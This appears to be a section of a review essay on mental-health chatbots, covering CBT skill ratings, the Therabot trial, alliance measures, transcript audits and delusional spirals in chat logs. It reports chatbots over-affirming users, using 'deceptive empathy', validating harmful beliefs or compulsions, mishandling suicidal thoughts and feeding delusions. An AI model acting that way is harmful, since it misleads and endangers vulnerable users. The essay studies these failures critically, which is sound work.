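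The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, such as communicating empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse on skills specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying a student's key beliefs, guiding the student towards a discovery and adapting a technique to the student. A score for empathy alone would probably have ranked the chatbot above the therapists, while the full scale ranked it level with them or below.

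The total score can also hide this pattern. Six of the 11 items cover general skills and five cover CBT skills. A chatbot that earned 5 points on every general item and 2 on every CBT item would total 40 points (30 + 10) and pass, despite its poor CBT technique.

The empathy ratings also have weaknesses, because the raters knew they were grading an AI system and rated text with a scale designed for audio or video. Herbener points out that chatbots tend to affirm users too much, and suggests that assessing them may require new methods. If a student says "Everyone could see I was terrified", a chatbot might reply that this must have felt humiliating. A rater could reasonably give credit for the empathy, but a CBT therapist would go on to ask how the student knew what everyone could see.

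None of the grades measures whether the students felt better afterwards, so the study can't connect them to outcomes. Herbener says that observable skill is different from clinical effectiveness, and that nobody knows whether a chatbot's positive regard has the same effect as a person's when clients know it comes from a chatbot. The study did come close to measuring attunement, because raters judged the chatbot's empathy across a whole session.

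Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports a clearer result from a smaller study. Acevedo and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a psychiatrist experienced in CBT, both working by text, and the psychiatrist consistently scored better. An experienced specialist is a more demanding standard than the average of 18 studies, which included therapists of varying skill. But the result may depend on that one psychiatrist and on a version of ChatGPT that newer models have replaced.

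### The Therabot trial

Therabot has stronger evidence because researchers measured symptoms in a randomised trial. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

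Therabot is a language model trained on therapy dialogues that experts wrote or selected. For four weeks it prompted users every day to talk, and for another four weeks they could still use it but received no prompts. Users sent an average of 260 messages each (range 1 to 1,557). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they spent an average of about six hours using Therabot.

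The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The figures below are average changes since the start of the trial, taken from The Mental Elf's independent appraisal, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

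The average Therabot user's score fell by more than five points, and a fall of at least five is clinically meaningful for an individual. But by eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved 53% as much as Therabot users, so only about half of the users' improvement can be credited to having access to Therabot. Dartmouth's headline figure, a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among users, doesn't subtract the improvement on the waiting list.

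Therabot users also improved more than people on the waiting list in the other two conditions. After four weeks, the difference was a Cohen's d of 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. After eight weeks, it was 0.79 and 0.63. The confidence intervals are wide. The eight-week interval for weight concerns runs from 0.07 to 1.18, so the lasting benefit could be large or trivial.

Users also completed a short version of the Working Alliance Inventory, averaging about 3.6 out of 5. Heinz and colleagues describe this score as comparable to what outpatients report about human therapists. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative review, calls it moderate. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told Dartmouth that the team hadn't expected people to treat the software almost like a friend.

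The trial was well run in several respects. Only seven people dropped out, and the researchers tried to keep contact with the two groups similar. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so their answers may have been influenced by hope for a new treatment or disappointment at being told to wait. The Mental Elf adds that about 27% of participants were already in treatment. Randomisation should have spread them fairly evenly between the groups, so this is a smaller problem for the comparison than the lack of blinding.

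### Why a good alliance doesn't explain the improvement

The Therabot trial randomly assigned access to the chatbot, so its results don't establish that Therabot worked because users felt understood. Users also received daily prompts and CBT techniques, and could write to it in the middle of the night. Writing about a problem every day might have helped even if the replies had been mediocre.

Researchers who want to know how a treatment works often divide its total effect into two parts:

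total effect = direct effect + a × b.

Here *a* is how much the treatment changes the alliance, and *b* is how much a change in the alliance changes symptoms. If one chatbot raised the alliance by 0.5 points more than another, and each extra point reduced depression by 2 points, the alliance would account for 1 point of the difference in depression between them. In the Therabot trial, *a* can't be calculated because people on the waiting list had no chatbot or therapist to rate. The alliance could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the 3.5-point difference.

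The other quantity, b, is no easier to establish, because improvement may raise alliance ratings, as it may with human therapists. Even if the ratings were collected before the improvement, a hopeful or sociable person might both rate the alliance highly and recover quickly.

Alliance also differs from attunement, because a user can agree with a chatbot's goals and tasks without feeling that it has grasped their mood. In an example from Dartmouth, Therabot answers a user who feels nervous and overwhelmed with "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." Under the EPITOME scheme for peer support, this reply would probably earn credit for exploring the feeling but none for warmth or stated understanding. One reply can't represent the whole system, but it suggests that a chatbot can help people without scoring highly on every measure of empathy. Heinz and colleagues didn't report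 attunement scores for Therabot's replies, so any link between its attunement and its results is an inference.

Staff also supervised Therabot, reading its messages after it sent them and contacting participants when something went wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The 106 users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total, so staff intervened about once per thousand user messages.

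Failures this rare would hardly affect an average attunement score, and the trial can't show how users would have fared without staff to catch the failures. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI system is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

### Other trials that measured the relationship

A trial can test the relationship more directly by comparing two chatbots, because both groups then have a chatbot to rate. In *Anna vs. Judith*, researchers randomly assigned people with social anxiety disorder to four weeks with an AI system that delivered either psychodynamic therapy, which explores inner conflicts and past relationships, or CBT. Participants rated their symptoms and the alliance every week.

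| Average alliance rating | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychodynamic chatbot | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| CBT chatbot | 21.7 | 24.2 |

The researchers found no difference between the groups in how the alliance developed, so comparing them is a poor test of whether alliance matters. If one chatbot had reduced anxiety more, the alliance could hardly have been the reason, because it was nearly the same in both groups, and if both had reduced anxiety equally, it might have helped both or neither. Participants also rated the alliance highly in the first week, before much therapy had taken place, so the ratings may partly reflect a good first impression.

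Weekly ratings are still better than a single rating at the end. Researchers can check whether a participant whose alliance is stronger than their own average in week 2 has fewer symptoms than their average in week 3. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of stable differences, such as how sociable they are, but not of temporary ones. For example, a participant who got good news in week 2 might feel closer to the chatbot that week and less anxious the next.

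The narrative review of CBT chatbots found that trials did not assess alliance uniformly, and that many measured satisfaction or ease of use instead. In one trial that did measure alliance, users of a chatbot called XiaoE reported a significantly stronger alliance than people given an e-book. An e-book can't discuss goals or respond to the reader, so almost any chatbot should score higher, even a poorly attuned one.

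The review found no serious harm that researchers attributed directly to a chatbot. But the trials recorded harm inconsistently, and some didn't report on it at all. A developer who used these trials to show that high alliance and safety go together would partly be treating missing data as evidence of safety.

Another trial used deception to separate the effect of what a helper writes from the effect of what clients believe about its source. Huang, Wu and Yang assigned young adults with anxiety to CBT from an AI system, CBT from a human whom participants believed to be an AI, or no treatment. Both treatment groups thought they were talking to a machine, so a preference for human company could not explain a difference between them, though technique, timing or attunement could. The design can't answer Herbener's question about how clients interpret a chatbot's kindness, because that would require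 giving people the same replies labelled as coming from different sources.

The measures in that trial included anxiety, sleep, confidence about exercising and how much participants thought the therapy had helped. These outcomes are useful, but none of them measures how well a reply fitted someone's feelings.

### What psychologists found in the transcripts

Trials compare averages, so researchers also need people to read individual conversations for signs of harm. Iftikhar and colleagues did this with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, which they instructed to act as counsellors using CBT or dialectical behaviour therapy (which teaches skills for handling strong emotions). Asianet Newsable reports that seven peer counsellors with CBT experience held self-counselling sessions with the models, and three licensed clinical psychologists reviewed selected transcripts.

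They identified 15 risks in five areas, which OrthoAtlanta's *AI Therapist?* summarises. The audit didn't calculate a score for emotional fit, so the last column of the table is an inference about how such a score would respond.

| Area | Examples from the audit | Likely effect on a score for emotional fit |
|---|---|---|
| Generic context | Ignoring a person's background | Slightly lower, if the scorer notices |
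| Poor collaboration | Steering too strongly, or reinforcing harmful beliefs | Lower for steering, but possibly higher for agreeing |
| Deceptive empathy | Saying "I understand" without grasping the emotion | Higher |
| Bias | Gender, religious or cultural prejudice | Little, unless it shows in the tone |
| Weak crisis response | Mishandling suicidal thoughts | Little, if the reply sounds caring |

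The clearest danger is a reply that validates a belief along with the feeling. If a user writes, "My sister hasn't rung for two weeks. She obviously can't stand me," a chatbot might answer, "That rejection must hurt so much. You deserve people who make time for you." This responds well to the hurt, but it also assumes that the sister has rejected the user, which may not be true. A better reply would acknowledge the hurt and ask what else might explain the silence. Exploring other explanations is one of the CBT skills that Herbener and colleagues' chatbot struggled with.

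The Ticker's *Research shows chatbots struggle to meet key ethical standards* describes "deceptive empathy" as language that signals understanding from systems that can't genuinely interpret emotions. This complaint differs from the others because it concerns what the words imply about the chatbot. A user might find "I understand" comforting and come to no harm, or might trust the chatbot too much and stop looking for human help. The audit found the phrases in transcripts, but establishing their effect would take a study that followed users.

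The EPITOME classifier also misclassified stock phrases of this kind, so an automatic scorer might give high scores to sentences the psychologists marked as a risk.

The audit can't show how often these problems occur. Suppose a team runs 100 sessions, and psychologists find a serious problem in 15 of the 20 transcripts they read. If the team picked those 20 at random, about 75% of all the sessions probably have a problem, but if it picked the most worrying ones, the figure could be as low as 15%. Peer counsellors are also unusual users, because they know what good counselling looks like and may probe for weaknesses that other people would never encounter.

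An audit of AI transcripts alone also can't show whether human counsellors would have done better. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier study by Iftikhar and colleagues, compared an LLM with human peer counsellors. Seven peer counsellors spent a year testing and refining the LLM's instructions. The researchers then recreated text sessions that peer counsellors had held with clients, using the LLM as counsellor, and three clinical psychologists compared the two versions. Recreating sessions makes the comparison fairer because both counsellors face the same problem. But, as in other tests that reuse recorded conversations, the original client couldn't react to the LLM.

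GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a more recent and much larger evaluation of 810 conversations, which found that AI systems frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. Attunement could contribute to this. If someone with a fear of germs writes that they need to wash their hands again, the reply "Of course you do, you need to feel safe" is attuned to the fear but encourages the compulsion. This link is also an inference, and a failure rate among conversations chosen for a safety evaluation wouldn't be the rate in everyday use.

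### Delusional spirals in chat logs

Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs of delusional spirals, an extreme form of the same problem in which a person's false belief grows over a long exchange with a chatbot that goes along with it. For example, a user might write excitedly that the numbers on passing buses are messages meant for them. The reply "You're seeing something other people have missed" would match the user's excitement. A calm reply that questioned the belief and asked how the user had been sleeping would match it much less well but would be far safer.

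A reply may also look harmless on its own. "That sounds important to you, tell me more" is good listening in most conversations, but repeating it several hundred times to someone who is losing touch with reality could help build the delusion. Grading each reply separately and averaging the scores could miss this, because each reply would seem attentive. The experiments that trained models to be warmer give this concern some support, though they used quiz questions, not people with delusions.

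Logs in which a spiral has already occurred are the right place to study how spirals develop, because a random sample of chats might contain none. But logs selected for containing a spiral can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. If researchers collected logs from 50 people who went through one, the logs would look the same whether those people came from 10,000 users or from 10 million, so the risk could be one in 200 or one in 200,000.

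Percentages of messages also need careful interpretation. Even if a chatbot affirmed the user in 60% of its messages in these logs, it might affirm people who never develop a delusion just as often. One person who wrote half the messages could also determine most of the result. Even a clear difference from ordinary chats wouldn't establish what caused the spirals, because people who are becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot for longer and invite more agreement.

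The connection between these spirals and attunement scores is also inferred. Researchers could test it by running a scorer on logs that contain spirals and on equally long, equally emotional conversations that ended well. If the scores stayed high or rose while a user's belief became more extreme, the scorer would be giving high marks to replies that a clinician would want to stop.
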